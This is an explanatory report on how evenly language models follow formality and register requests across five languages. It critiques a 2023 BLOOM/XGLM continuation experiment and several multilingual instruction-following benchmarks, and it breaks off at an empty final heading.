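# How evenly language models follow style and register instructions across languages

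## What style control means and how languages mark register

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Most large models work in many languages, and people ask them for a particular style as well as content, such as a formal letter, a chatty message or a reply in Egyptian Arabic. Style control is how closely the writing follows such requests. It varies between languages, even within one model. The evidence is weaker than one might expect for both of the usual explanations, which are that some languages have less training text than others and that smaller models perform worse.

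Part of the unevenness may come from the languages themselves, because writing casually is a different job in each of them.

### One request in five languages

Take a single request: ask a friend where the nearest mosque is, casually. The table sets a casual version beside one for a stranger.

| Language | Formal, to a stranger | Casual, to a friend | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Could you tell me where the nearest mosque is? | Hey, where's the closest mosque? | Contractions, slang, choice of verbs |
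| French | Pourriez-vous m'indiquer où se trouve la mosquée la plus proche ? | Tu sais où est la mosquée la plus proche ? | *Vous* or *tu*, verb form, level of vocabulary |
| Spanish | ¿Sabe usted dónde está la mezquita más cercana? | Oye, ¿sabes dónde está la mezquita más cercana? | *Usted* or *tú*, verb form |
| Bengali | Apni ki janen shobcheye kachher moshjid kothay? | Tui ki janish shobcheye kachher moshjid kothay? | *Apni*, *tumi* or *tui*, verb form |
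| Arabic | Ayna aqrab masjid? | Fēn aqrab masjid? | Modern Standard Arabic or a dialect |

English has one "you" for everybody, so a writer has to signal casualness through many small choices. *In What Languages are Generative Language Models the Most Formal?* (Ersoy, Vizcarra and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in these five languages, gives rules for telling formal from informal text in each. Its signs of informal English are contractions, abbreviations, colloquial expressions, faulty grammar and spelling, and a lot of talk about people and opinions. They also include phrasal verbs ("find out" for "discover") and verbs that carry little meaning of their own, like "take" in "take a look". A message can lack any one of these and still sound casual, so formality in English is a matter of degree.

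In French, a writer addressing one person must choose between *tu* and *vous*, and the verb must agree. French speakers also distinguish three levels of language: *familier*, for friends and family, with slang and loose grammar; *courant*, the neutral everyday level; and *soutenu*, for legal documents, literature or speaking to a judge. Ersoy and colleagues had only two labels and grouped *courant* with *familier* as "informal", so a correct, neutral French sentence counts as informal in their data.

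Spanish has a similar two-way choice between *tú* and *usted*. Speakers often drop the pronoun, so the verb ending may be the only sign of the difference (*sabes* or *sabe*). But a sentence shows the choice only if it addresses somebody, and a news report or an encyclopaedia entry rarely does. For such text, Ersoy and colleagues relied on weaker signs: third-person writing tends to be formal and first-person writing informal, and paragraphs look more formal than dialogue.

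Pronouns like these are common in Europe and rarer elsewhere. In *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns*, the linguist Helmbrecht surveyed 207 languages and found no politeness distinction in the word for "you" in 136 of them. Another 49 have a two-way distinction, 15 have more levels, and in seven, speakers mostly avoid the pronoun when they want to be polite. The multi-level systems cluster in South Asia. Helmbrecht also points out that languages with matching forms can have different rules for using them. A French speaker keeps saying *vous* to a new mother-in-law, while a German speaker would use the familiar *du*. A writer or a model therefore needs to know these rules as well as the forms.

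Bengali has three levels of address. According to *BANGLASOCIALBENCH* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026), a test of socially appropriate Bengali, speakers use *apni* for elders, authority figures and strangers, *tumi* for peers and for polite address to someone junior, and *tui* for close friends, siblings and children. The verb has to agree, so "you know" is *apni janen*, *tumi jano* or *tui janish*. These are honorifics, forms that mark respect for a person, and a wrong one can give offence even in an otherwise faultless sentence. Bengali also has a respectful word for "he" or "she", *tini*, and a plain one, *se*. Vocabulary affects register too, since words of Sanskrit origin sound more formal.

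In the mosque request, "casually" therefore does not determine which Bengali form to use, because a friend may be addressed as *tumi* or *tui*, depending on how close the two people are. The labels "formal" and "informal" also cannot distinguish all three levels. Ersoy and colleagues present the commands *dao* and *de* ("give") as a formal and informal pair, but *dao* is the *tumi* form and *de* is the *tui* form, so the middle level is labelled formal.

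To change register in Arabic, a writer switches to another variety of the language. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the formal written language that Arab countries share. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024), a study of how well models handle Arabic dialects, notes that MSA has no native speakers, because people grow up with a regional dialect and learn MSA later, and that many who had little schooling never master it. The paper gives the sentence "I want to tell you something very good" in MSA, Egyptian and Jordanian Arabic, and the three versions have no word in common. In the mosque question only one word changes, from *ayna* ("where") to the Egyptian *fēn*, but under the rule of Ersoy and colleagues one dialect word is enough to make a text informal. This rule draws a sharp line through what Arabic linguists have described as a continuum, with several grades between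 street speech and the classical language.

Casual Arabic also varies by country. In a sample chat in the Jais Team's *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of models built mainly for Arabic, the standard greeting *kayfa ḥāluka* ("how are you") becomes *izzayak* in Egypt, *shlōnak* in the Gulf and *kīf dāyir* in Morocco. A model asked to write casually therefore has to choose a country as well. Dialect reflects where a speaker comes from and register reflects the occasion, but the two are linked in Arabic because people use dialect on casual occasions.

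### The terms

Style is the way a text is written, as opposed to its content, and includes word choice, sentence form and tone. Register is the variety of a language that suits a situation, such as legal prose, news or chat between friends. Formality is the dimension of register that runs from casual to formal. Researchers measure it more often than any other dimension, probably because every language they compare has some form of it.

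A model's default style is the style it produces when the prompt specifies none. Its controllability is how far its output changes in the requested direction when the request changes. A model with a very formal default can still be easy to control if it drops the formality when a user asks.

### Continuing, obeying and inferring

Studies of style control give models at least three different tasks, and success at one says little about the others.

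In a continuation task, the model receives the start of a text and continues it. The prompt contains no style instruction, so the style of the opening is the only cue. Ersoy and colleagues used this method with openings of about 15 words taken from formal and informal sources. If a casual opening leads to a casual continuation, the model can evidently recognise the style and produce more of it, but the task doesn't test whether the model would follow an instruction to write casually.

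An instruction task tests this by naming the style. Robinson and colleagues took existing English prompts that asked for answers in various languages and replaced the language names with those of Arabic dialects. In a separate test, the user wrote in dialect and the model only had to reply in the same dialect. This is closer to continuation because the cue is in the user's own language. Some models that had only been through the first stage of training were among the best at staying in the user's dialect but failed completely when explicitly asked for a dialect, so they would rank quite differently on the two tests.

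In an inference task, the model has to work out the right register from context, without a sample or an instruction. Sijan and colleagues describe a situation in Bengali, including the people's ages and roles, the setting and the purpose of the conversation, and the model has to choose the right pronoun. The task requires knowledge of social rules as well as forms. But the model only has to choose a pronoun, not keep it and its verbs consistent through a whole letter.

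Real requests mix explicit style instructions with social facts that imply a register. In the mosque example, "casually" is an instruction, while "a friend" is a social fact from which a Bengali writer infers that the pronoun should be *tumi* or *tui*.

### Measuring control

The obvious way to score a model is to request formal text and count how often formal text arrives. This rewards a model that can do nothing else. The control difference avoids the trap by comparing what happens after opposite cues:

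control difference = P(formal output given formal cue) − P(formal output given informal cue)

P is the share of outputs, and the result is in percentage points. Suppose two models each receive 100 formal requests and 100 informal ones. Model A writes formally every time, so it scores 100% on the formal requests, but its control difference is 100 − 100 = 0. Model B writes formally after 70 of the formal requests and 10 of the informal ones, so its control difference is 70 − 10 = 60 points. Model B scores lower on the formal requests, but unlike model A, it changes its register in response to what the user wants.

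Many studies instead report how often a formal cue led to formal text and how often an informal cue led to informal text. If every output is labeled either formal or informal, the percentage of formal text after an informal cue is 100 minus the percentage of informal text. The control difference is then the sum of the two reported percentages minus 100. For model B, that is 70 + 90 − 100, which is again 60.

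The control difference does not show whether a model favours formal or casual text. A model that writes formally 95% of the time after a formal cue and 55% after an informal one has a control difference of 40 points, and so does a model with shares of 45% and 5%. The first often writes formally when asked for informal text, while the second often writes casually when asked for formal text, so both shares are needed to see which request a model fails to follow.

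Comparing languages is also difficult because "formal" does not mean the same thing in each. A strict rule, like the French one that counts neutral prose as informal, lowers the share of outputs labelled formal after both kinds of cue. Subtracting one share from the other cancels only part of this effect, because if hardly any output can pass as formal, both shares are near zero and their difference must be small. Small gaps between languages may therefore reflect the labelling rules more than the models. Inference tasks are usually scored by plain accuracy, which has the original problem that a model that always answers *apni* is right whenever *apni* is acceptable. Sijan and colleagues count either of two pronouns as correct where native speakers accepted both, so guessing at random among the three pronouns would score 42.2% across all the pronoun questions.

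### Training stages and resource levels

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting base model continues a prompt but has not learned to follow instructions in it. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using instructions with example answers and judgments about which of several answers people prefer. Jais 2 was trained in all these ways, and its instruction training included separate material for standard and dialectal Arabic. Both stages can affect a model's style. Robinson and colleagues suspect that pretraining text contains many Arabic dialects while post-training examples are mostly in Modern Standard Arabic with an official tone. If so, a model could be able to write in a dialect but still tend not to use it.

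A language's resource level is the amount of material available in it for these stages. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, sorted the world's languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5, by the number of labelled datasets (collections that people have annotated for some task) in two large catalogues and the amount of unlabelled text, measured by the number of Wikipedia pages. English, French and Spanish are in class 5. Bengali is in class 3, whose languages have a strong presence on the web but too little labelled data.

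The terms "high-resource" and "lower-resource" are less precise than these classes. *MMLU-ProX* (2025), a multilingual exam for models, ranks 28 languages other than English partly by the same scheme and puts Arabic sixth and Bengali seventeenth. A translation study, *From LLM to NMT* (2024), labels both high-resource. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) places both in the middle tier. Bengali has fewer resources than English, French and Spanish but more than most of the world's languages.

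None of these labels takes register into account. Wikipedia is written in encyclopaedic prose, so adding pages there doesn't give a language any more casual conversation. *Building Better* (2024), a survey of people who build language datasets, lists Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) among the high-resource languages and Egyptian, Moroccan and Algerian Arabic among the mid- to low-resource ones. When a table lists "Arabic" as high-resource, it usually means MSA, the formal register, but a user who wants casual Arabic is asking for one of the other varieties.

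The shortage affects more than style. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) tested 19 models on the same multiple-choice knowledge questions in five dialects, and the models did substantially worse than in MSA or English. Text is also scarce for some varieties within each dialect. Egyptian is the dialect best covered by language technology, but according to *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026), "Egyptian" has come to mean the speech of educated people in Cairo. Speakers of prestigious varieties have the means to write online, so the next models train on their text and favour the same varieties again.

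## The 2023 formality experiment in five languages

In both of the larger models that Ersoy and colleagues tested, the share of formal outputs changed much more between formal and informal cues in Spanish, Bengali and Arabic than in English or French. If control over style depended mainly on how much text a language has, the models should have responded to the cues more reliably in English than in Arabic or Bengali. But the cues came from different kinds of text in different languages, which may account for much of the gap.

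### How the experiment worked

The experiment used two families of base models, which had no post-training. Meta's XGLM (2021) covers 30 languages, and BLOOM (2022), from the research collaboration BigScience, covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The experiment used each family in two sizes, with about 3 billion and about 7 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The figures below are for the larger pair, BLOOM 7.1B and XGLM 7.5B, which are small by today's standards.

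Each model received neutral, formal and informal openings. The neutral openings were one to three common words, enough to fix the language without suggesting a style, such as "The" in English, *C'est* in French or *Por la* in Spanish. Each language had ten of these, and each model continued each one ten times. The formal and informal openings were about 15 words long and were cut from sentences in existing collections. Each model wrote 100 continuations for each kind of opening in each language, so the four models produced 1,200 outputs per language and 6,000 in total.

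The models picked each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from the 50 most likely candidates, with more weight on the likelier ones. Outputs had to be 30 to 150 tokens long. To keep out computer code, the researchers blocked every token that contained a bracket or a backslash. This also kept the models from producing smileys like ":)", a common sign of casual writing, although they could still produce emojis.

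One native or proficient speaker of each language then labelled all 1,200 outputs as formal, informal or incohesive. Outputs were incohesive if they were in the wrong language, made no sense, contained computer code or were too short to judge. The annotators saw the outputs in random order and without their openings. Hiding the openings was a good precaution, because an annotator who knew that a text followed a rap lyric might have been quicker to call it informal.

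Ersoy and colleagues used human annotators because they knew of no automatic classifier that covered all five languages. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026), a study of formality datasets, tested a multilingual classifier on English texts whose formality human raters had clearly agreed on. It got every formal text right and every informal text wrong, so it must have been labelling everything as formal. With that classifier, every model in the 2023 experiment would have seemed to write formally even when told to write informally.

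In one Bengali example, the opening was a formal sentence from one of the datasets, saying that being unable to cry is also very hard. XGLM continued it with an emotional exclamation about how much the people we pin our hopes on can change, which was labeled informal. BLOOM continued it as a news report about an actor's death, including the hospital and the time of day. This was labeled formal, so BLOOM had preserved the formality of the opening. But it had also switched from personal reflection to journalism, and someone who wanted help with the text would be unlikely to say it had followed the style.

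### What the models wrote without a cue

For the neutral openings, Ersoy and colleagues excluded incohesive outputs and subtracted the percentage of informal outputs from the percentage of formal ones. A result of 0 means an even split, and 100 means every cohesive output was formal.

| Language | BLOOM 7.1B | XGLM 7.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 100 | 83 |
| Spanish | 67 | 45 |
| French | 14 | 32 |
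| Bengali | −3 | 33 |
| English | −13 | 8 |

None of BLOOM's usable Arabic outputs after neutral openings contained dialect. Ersoy and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of Modern Standard Arabic in its training text. In Spanish, most continuations by both models resembled news or Wikipedia articles. BLOOM's informal English and French consisted largely of dialogue. XGLM's Bengali leaned formal partly because many outputs resembled Islamic religious texts, which the annotator considered formal.

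The paper concludes that both models tend to write formally in all five languages. This is too strong, since BLOOM's figures for Bengali and English are negative. The smaller figures may also be due to chance. In a sample of 100, a model that really wrote formally half of the time could easily produce a difference of up to 20 points in either direction. The true margin is probably wider, because each set of ten outputs shared an opening, so one unusual opening could affect a tenth of the sample. The strong preference for formal text in Arabic and Spanish is well outside this range, but BLOOM's results in English, French and Bengali are not.

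The neutral openings may not have been equally neutral either. The English ones included "I", "You" and "We", which lead easily to personal talk, and the English labelling rules treat a focus on people and opinions as a sign of informality. The Spanish ones were mostly articles and prepositions, such as *Los* ("the") and *Para un* ("for a"), with no first- or second-person pronouns. They lead more naturally to third-person sentences, which the Spanish rules tend to count as formal. One French opening was *ça* ("that"), which is more colloquial than the alternative *cela*. The choice of openings may therefore explain some of the 80-point gap between Spanish and English in BLOOM.

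### How far the cues changed the output

For the longer openings, Ersoy and colleagues report how often the output matched the opening's formality, again excluding incohesive outputs. They do not report control differences, so the ones in the table were calculated from their figures for this report.

| Language | BLOOM: formal kept formal | BLOOM: informal kept informal | BLOOM: control difference | XGLM: formal kept formal | XGLM: informal kept informal | XGLM: control difference |
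|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 83.8% | 96.8% | 80.6 | 86.9% | 75.8% | 62.7 |
| Bengali | 74.0% | 91.9% | 65.9 | 75.5% | 98.8% | 74.3 |
| Arabic | 93.5% | 51.1% | 44.6 | 88.6% | 76.7% | 65.3 |
| English | 27.6% | 94.0% | 21.6 | 34.4% | 84.7% | 19.1 |
| French | 25.8% | 66.7% | −7.5 | 54.0% | 75.6% | 29.6 |

English ranked fourth of the five languages in BLOOM and last in XGLM. The problem was almost entirely with the formal openings. BLOOM continued 94% of the informal English openings informally, but it also continued 72% of the formal ones informally. French was worse. BLOOM wrote formally after 25.8% of the formal openings and 33.3% of the informal ones, so formal openings did not make its output more formal.

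In Arabic, by contrast, BLOOM nearly always stayed formal after a formal opening but stayed informal after only 51.1% of informal ones. That rate looks poor on its own, but it is a large change from BLOOM's default, which produced no informal outputs after neutral openings. XGLM moved even further, from about 8% informal outputs after neutral openings to 77% after informal ones. So a very formal default did not prevent either model from responding to a casual cue. In English, where the default was close to an even split, formal and informal cues made much less difference.

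### Where the cues came from

In English and French, formal openings made the output less formal than neutral openings did. BLOOM's French output was formal 57% of the time after neutral openings and only 25.8% of the time after formal ones. In English, its share of formal output fell from 43.5% to 27.6%. XGLM's share fell from 54% to 34.4% in English and from 66% to 54% in French, although the French drop is small enough to be chance. In Spanish and Bengali, formal openings left the share unchanged or raised it, and in Arabic, where it was already above 90%, it fell by a few points. The English and French openings labelled "formal" seem to have worked as mildly casual cues.

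The sources suggest why.

| Language | Formal openings | Informal openings |
|---|---|---|
| French | Yahoo Answers posts (the XFORMAL dataset) | The same dataset |
| English | Yahoo Answers posts (the GYAFC dataset) | The same dataset |
| Arabic | Online comments | The same dataset |
| Bengali | Sentences that crowdworkers had rated for formality | The same dataset, plus microblog posts |
| Spanish | Wikipedia | Rap lyrics |

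Yahoo Answers was a website where people asked and answered each other's questions. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025), a study of how translation changes style, also uses GYAFC and XFORMAL, and describes both as Yahoo Answers text annotated for formality. Both datasets are mainly meant for training programs to make casual text formal, so they pair casual sentences with more formal rewrites. Correcting the spelling and removing the slang from a question about an ex-boyfriend doesn't change its subject. A model trained on many such discussions may well continue in the tone people usually use for them. In English, the labelling rules would then also count the personal subject and the opinions as signs of informality.

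The Spanish test was much easier. Encyclopaedia articles and rap lyrics differ in subject, vocabulary, sentence length and layout as well as formality, so a model can score nearly 100 points by continuing articles as articles and songs as songs. It has to recognise the genre, but it doesn't have to say the same thing in a different register, as it would if a user asked for a more formal version of a letter.

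Arabic falls between these cases. Both kinds of opening came from one collection of online comments, so they were closer to each other in genre than the Spanish ones. They differed in whether the comment contained dialect. Even a short opening could give the model a clear signal, because the language variety changed and not just the tone.

Some of the informal Bengali openings came from microblogs, where posts have a recognisable look. XGLM's informal Bengali outputs averaged about 15 punctuation marks each, compared with three in its formal ones, and about one emoji for every three outputs, compared with almost none. An annotator could often have identified such text as informal without looking at a pronoun or a verb ending. XGLM's control difference of 74.3 therefore shows that it could distinguish these kinds of text and continue them, but not that it could choose correctly between *apni*,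 *tumi* and *tui*, or keep to one of them.

The source table lists the languages roughly in order of how much their formal and informal sources differed, and BLOOM's control differences rise in the same order, from French to Spanish. Five languages are too few to prove that the sources caused this ranking, and whether the Arabic cues differed more than the English ones, for example, is partly a matter of judgement. XGLM fits less well, with Spanish only third. Still, the choice of sources explains BLOOM's ranking at least as well as anything about the languages themselves.

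### Labels and settings

The French annotator counted *courant*, the neutral everyday level, as informal. A polite rewrite of a Yahoo Answers post is probably closer to *courant* than to the elevated *soutenu*, so a model that continued it at the same level would have failed the test. This may explain some of the low French scores, but it cannot fully explain them, because the same annotator, using the same rule, labelled 57% of BLOOM's French as formal after neutral openings.

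Each language also had only one annotator, so nobody can tell from the data how often a second French speaker would have agreed with the first, or whether the English annotator was stricter than the Spanish one. Any difference between languages could come partly from the different annotators and the different rules they applied. The rules also leave more room for judgement in some languages than in others. In Arabic, a single dialect word makes a text informal, whereas the English annotator has to weigh contractions, choice of verbs, errors and subject matter. The Arabic labels are probably more consistent as a result, but a relaxed, friendly message in Modern Standard Arabic counts as formal.

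The researchers adjusted the generation settings to get fluent text in each language. They used a temperature of 0.8 for French and Spanish, and 1 for Arabic, Bengali and English, where they also applied a cut-off that excluded the least likely words. A lower temperature makes a model pick the likeliest words more often, which might make its text more typical and perhaps more formal. The different settings therefore make comparisons between the two groups of languages less certain. They cannot explain the gap between French and Spanish, which shared the same settings but ended up at opposite ends of BLOOM's ranking.

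The share of outputs that annotators discarded as incohesive also varied. Across all three kinds of opening, it was 18% for XGLM in French and 2.7% for BLOOM in Spanish. If a model produced incohesive text more often after one kind of cue than the other, discarding those outputs would make it look better than it was, because only its cohesive outputs would be counted.

### How much could be chance

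Each percentage in the preservation results rests on at most 100 outputs. A standard formula gives an idea of the uncertainty in a control difference:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ is the share of formal outputs after formal cues, p₂ is the share after informal cues, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of usable outputs. For BLOOM in French, p₁ is 0.258 and p₂ is 0.333, with about 91 usable outputs after each kind of cue. The standard error is about 6.7 points. Doubling it gives the usual 95% margin of about 13 points either way, so the true control difference could plausibly lie between −21 and 6 points. The cues probably had little effect on BLOOM's formality in French, rather than the opposite of the intended effect.

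The same calculation gives margins of about 8 to 14 points for the other control differences. XGLM's scores for Bengali, Arabic and Spanish are too close to rank, and so are its scores for English and French. But the gap between the first three languages and the last two is too large to be chance. Spanish, for example, is 33 points ahead of French. In BLOOM, Arabic is 23 points ahead of English.

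So the division into two groups is real for these prompts and annotators. A larger sample would measure it more precisely but would not make the comparison fairer, because rap lyrics would still differ from Wikipedia articles in the same ways. Both models show the division, but this adds little evidence because they had the same sources, annotators and rules.

### Comparing the two models within a language

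Comparisons between BLOOM and XGLM in the same language avoid most of these problems. Both models had the same sources of openings, annotator, labelling rules and generation settings, so these cannot explain why one did better. These are also the comparisons that Ersoy and colleagues tested statistically, using a permutation test, which shuffles the results between the two models many times and checks how often a gap as large as the observed one appears by chance.

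Four of the gaps between the larger models passed the test. XGLM kept informal Arabic openings informal more often than BLOOM (76.7% to 51.1%) and kept formal French openings formal more often (54.0% to 25.8%). BLOOM did better with informal openings in Spanish (96.8% to 75.8%) and English (94.0% to 84.7%). The same model also leads on the control difference in three of these languages, XGLM by 21 points in Arabic and 37 in French, and BLOOM by 18 in Spanish. In English the control differences are almost equal, because BLOOM's higher score on informal openings is offset by a lower score on formal ones.

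The most informative result in the experiment is that two models of about the same size had different strengths. The unevenness must therefore come partly from how each model was built or trained, and not only from the languages or the annotators' labelling.

BLOOM's outputs were about twice as long as XGLM's, which complicates the comparison. A longer text has more room for a contraction, a slang word or a line of dialogue that makes it informal. This could have lowered BLOOM's score on formal French and raised its score on informal Spanish. It cannot explain the Arabic result, because BLOOM's Arabic outputs were longer than XGLM's and still more formal.

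### What came after

Ersoy and colleagues suggested repeating the analysis with larger models and studying how training on human preferences changes the balance between formal and informal text. Both matter for anyone who uses an assistant today, since the researchers never asked a model to write in a particular style.

Research on the language of AI-written text has focused on English. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of such studies, found that Japanese and Chinese, the next most studied languages, appeared in only two articles each. It also found that BLOOM was the most frequently studied family of open models.

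Labelling has become much easier since then. In *Casual as an Anchor*, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly labelled 98% of the English texts on which the multilingual classifier had failed. Researchers could repeat the 2023 experiment with thousands of outputs per language and with matched openings, using one language model to judge another's output. They would first have to check the judge against native speakers in each language, since good results in English do not guarantee the same in Bengali or Arabic.

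Sijan and colleagues have since tested 12 post-trained models in Bengali. Most made far more errors by being too polite than by being too familiar, often choosing *apni* where speakers prefer *tumi* or *tui*. BLOOM, by contrast, split almost evenly between formal and informal Bengali after neutral openings. The tasks are too different to conclude that post-training made the models more formal. The newer models had to choose a pronoun for a described social situation, while BLOOM freely continued an opening of a word or two, and an annotator judged the whole text.

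## Benchmarks that give the same instructions in many languages

In the 2023 experiment, the cues came from different kinds of text in different languages, and no model received an instruction. Multilingual instruction benchmarks avoid both problems by giving post-trained models the same fixed set of requests in every language. Models score higher in English than in Arabic and Bengali, the reverse of the 2023 ranking. But most of the requests concern length, format and keywords, and the few benchmarks that cover tone rely on language models for scoring.

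### How a program checks an instruction

Many of these benchmarks derive from IFEval, a set of 541 English prompts that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. Each prompt contains at least one constraint that a simple program can check. In one example, the model must say how tall the world's tallest skyscraper was in 2000, use the word "skyscraper" at least eight times, and end with the exact words "Is there anything else I can help with?" The program checks only the word count and the ending, so a model can get the height wrong and still receive full marks.

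Instruction-level accuracy counts each constraint separately, while prompt-level accuracy requires a reply to meet all of them. If a reply ends correctly but uses "skyscraper" only six times, fewer than the prompt requires, it gets credit for one of two instructions but fails the prompt as a whole. Both scores have a strict version and a loose version that ignores small formatting differences.

*Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends IFEval to 30 languages, including all five of the main languages in this report, with 541 items in each. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 South Asian languages, including Bengali.

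### What survives translation

The same program can check the instruction "Use exactly three bullet points" in every language, because it can count bullet points in any script. For other instructions, researchers have to adapt the program as well as translate the text. Bengali sentences end in a vertical stroke instead of a full stop, so a sentence counter built for English would give wrong totals. Jayakumar and colleagues therefore added software made for Indic scripts.

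Arabic and Bengali scripts have no capital letters, so a model cannot follow a literal translation of "Write your whole answer in capital letters". Jayakumar and colleagues put "Respond in English." in front of such prompts, which makes the task possible but harder than the original, because a model prompted in Bengali has to switch languages before it can use capitals. Hindi had the smallest overall gap to English of the 14 languages, yet its gap was 28 points on these constraints, compared with 11 to 16 on the others. Part of the measured difference between English and Indic languages therefore comes from having to switch languages, which the English version doesn't require.

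Zeng and colleagues also report scores for letter case in Arabic and Chinese, and interpret the lower Arabic scores as a weakness in handling scripts. Neither script has letter case, so those items must test something else.

Translating keywords can change a test's difficulty in subtler ways. The English words "mom" and "mother" both became *mā̃* in a Hindi translation, so a prompt that had required two words now required only one. If the prompt contains one translation of a keyword and the checking program searches for another, a model that follows the instruction will fail. To prevent this, Jayakumar and colleagues translated the keywords first, inserted them into the English prompts and then translated the rest. A native speaker of each language checked the results, and the Bengali speaker accepted 454 of 490 translations.

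### Arabic, Bengali, French and Spanish against English

The table gives Marco-Bench-MIF scores for some of the strongest models evaluated, all from 2024, and for Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use. Each score is the average of prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy, in percent.

| Model | English | French | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.3 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 82.4 | 81.5 |
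| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.5 | 84.2 | 81.2 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.5 | 86.0 | 84.2 | 84.9 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 83.0 | 84.6 | 61.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.7 | 83.5 | 84.7 | 77.8 | 76.2 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 74.3 | 72.9 | 73.9 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| Average of all 25 models | 76.2 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 62.1 | 56.3 |

Average scores follow resource levels, with French and Spanish close to English, then Arabic, then Bengali. Individual models depart widely from this pattern. Llama scores 17 points lower in Arabic than in Bengali, while Aya does as well in Arabic as in English but scores 25 points lower in Bengali. As with BLOOM and XGLM, how each model was built must account for much of the unevenness.

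Zeng and colleagues suggest that scripts written from right to left are a particular difficulty. Llama's Arabic score seems to fit, but the same model reaches 78.5% in Hebrew and 73.7% in Urdu, which also run from right to left. (The paper's text gives the Urdu score as 54.7%, which is the Ukrainian figure in its own results.)

The paper's main finding is a gap of 25 to 35 points between high- and low-resource languages. According to the text, even Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores only 50 to 60% in Yoruba, Nepali and Kazakh, but its scores in the results table are 62.3%, 80.2% and 75.6%. Claude averages 84.7% in German, French and Chinese, so its gap is 12 points, or 7 without Yoruba. The same comparison across all 25 models gives a gap of 28 points. The reported range is therefore accurate for the full set, which includes many small models, but far too large for the best ones.

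Even a gap of 7 points between languages may have little to do with their resources. Claude scores 74.5% in Polish and 81.3% in Swahili, and GPT-4o shows nearly the same difference, although Polish has far more text online. Both models also do well in Czech, which is related to Polish, so a fault in the Polish items or in the program that checks them seems at least as likely as a real weakness in Polish.

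The newer models in IndicIFEval come closer to parity. Its translated set includes 321 prompts that native speakers accepted in every language, so scores can be compared directly with English. These are loose prompt-level scores, in percent.

| Model | English | Bengali | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 92.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 90.7 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.3 | 90.0 | 6.3 |
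| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 81.0 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.2 | 73.8 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6 | 77.0 | 14.6 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 77.3 | 42.7 | 34.6 |
| Average of all 22 models | 82.1 | 59.5 | 22.6 |

With 321 prompts, a gap of up to about four points could be due to chance, so Gemini 3 Pro may be as good in Bengali as in English on this test. Llama and Aya have large Bengali gaps in both benchmarks, but both adapt the same English prompts, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent tests would give. Jayakumar and colleagues also tested the Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning before the answer. Reasoning raised scores by roughly 5 to 8 points and narrowed the gap between English and the Indic languages in nearly every model.

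### Localised and locally written prompts

Localising a prompt means adapting its content as well as its language, for instance by replacing Thanksgiving with Diwali in a prompt for Indian readers. Zeng and colleagues compared localised prompts with plain machine translations in five languages, including Arabic and Spanish. They report in their abstract that machine translation lowers accuracy by 7 to 22%, but most of the differences in their detailed results are much smaller. Averaged over all models, localising raised prompt-level accuracy from 48.8% to 51.3% in Arabic, lowered it from 64.6% to 63.3% in Spanish, and changed it by at most 2.4 points in the other three languages. Instruction-level accuracy changed by as much as the abstract states only in Spanish, where it rose by 7.8 points.

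In Yoruba, localised items raised Claude's prompt-level score by 7 points but lowered GPT-4o's by 5. Most of the benchmark's languages, including French and Bengali, received full localisation only for items with a single format constraint, so their scores come from less thoroughly adapted items than the Arabic and Spanish scores do.

The prompts in IndicIFEval's second set were created directly in each language, not translated from English. Jayakumar and colleagues searched real text in each language for passages that already satisfied a constraint, such as containing a common word exactly twice. They then had Gemini 2.5 write a request that could have produced each passage. This method avoids arbitrary translated keywords and constraints that don't suit the language's word order. The Bengali checker accepted 409 of 502 prompts.

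Because the prompts differ between languages, scores on the grounded set cannot show whether models do worse in Bengali than in English or Hindi. The set also ranks models strangely. In Bengali, Gemini 3 Pro scores 66.0%, below the 71.4% of Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. On the translated prompts, the same two models scored 92.5% and 34.9%. The grounded set covers only six kinds of constraint, all about keywords, opening words or the number of sentences and paragraphs. The difference in ranking suggests that the set measures some quirk of those constraints more than a general ability to follow instructions.

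### What a pass leaves out

Jayakumar and colleagues sort IFEval's 25 constraint types into format, length, keywords, response language and English-only constraints such as capitals. None of these groups covers tone or politeness, so a Bengali letter with the right number of paragraphs and every keyword would pass even if it addressed a child as *apni*, the formal "you".

A gap on such a test is still only indirect evidence about style. A model that misreads Bengali instructions about length will probably misread some about tone. But a model can follow one kind of instruction well and another badly. The models in IndicIFEval were good at avoiding a forbidden word and much worse at including a required one. A model could therefore be much worse at following style instructions than format instructions, even in a language where it passes nearly every check. It could also follow style instructions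 better than its keyword scores suggest.

The wording of the requests may matter too. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out Arabic dialects and covers little politeness. They also warn that the language models used for localisation may have introduced a formal register. Their prompts could be more formal than what people type, and a formal request in Arabic is a cue for a formal reply.

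### Tests that score tone and role

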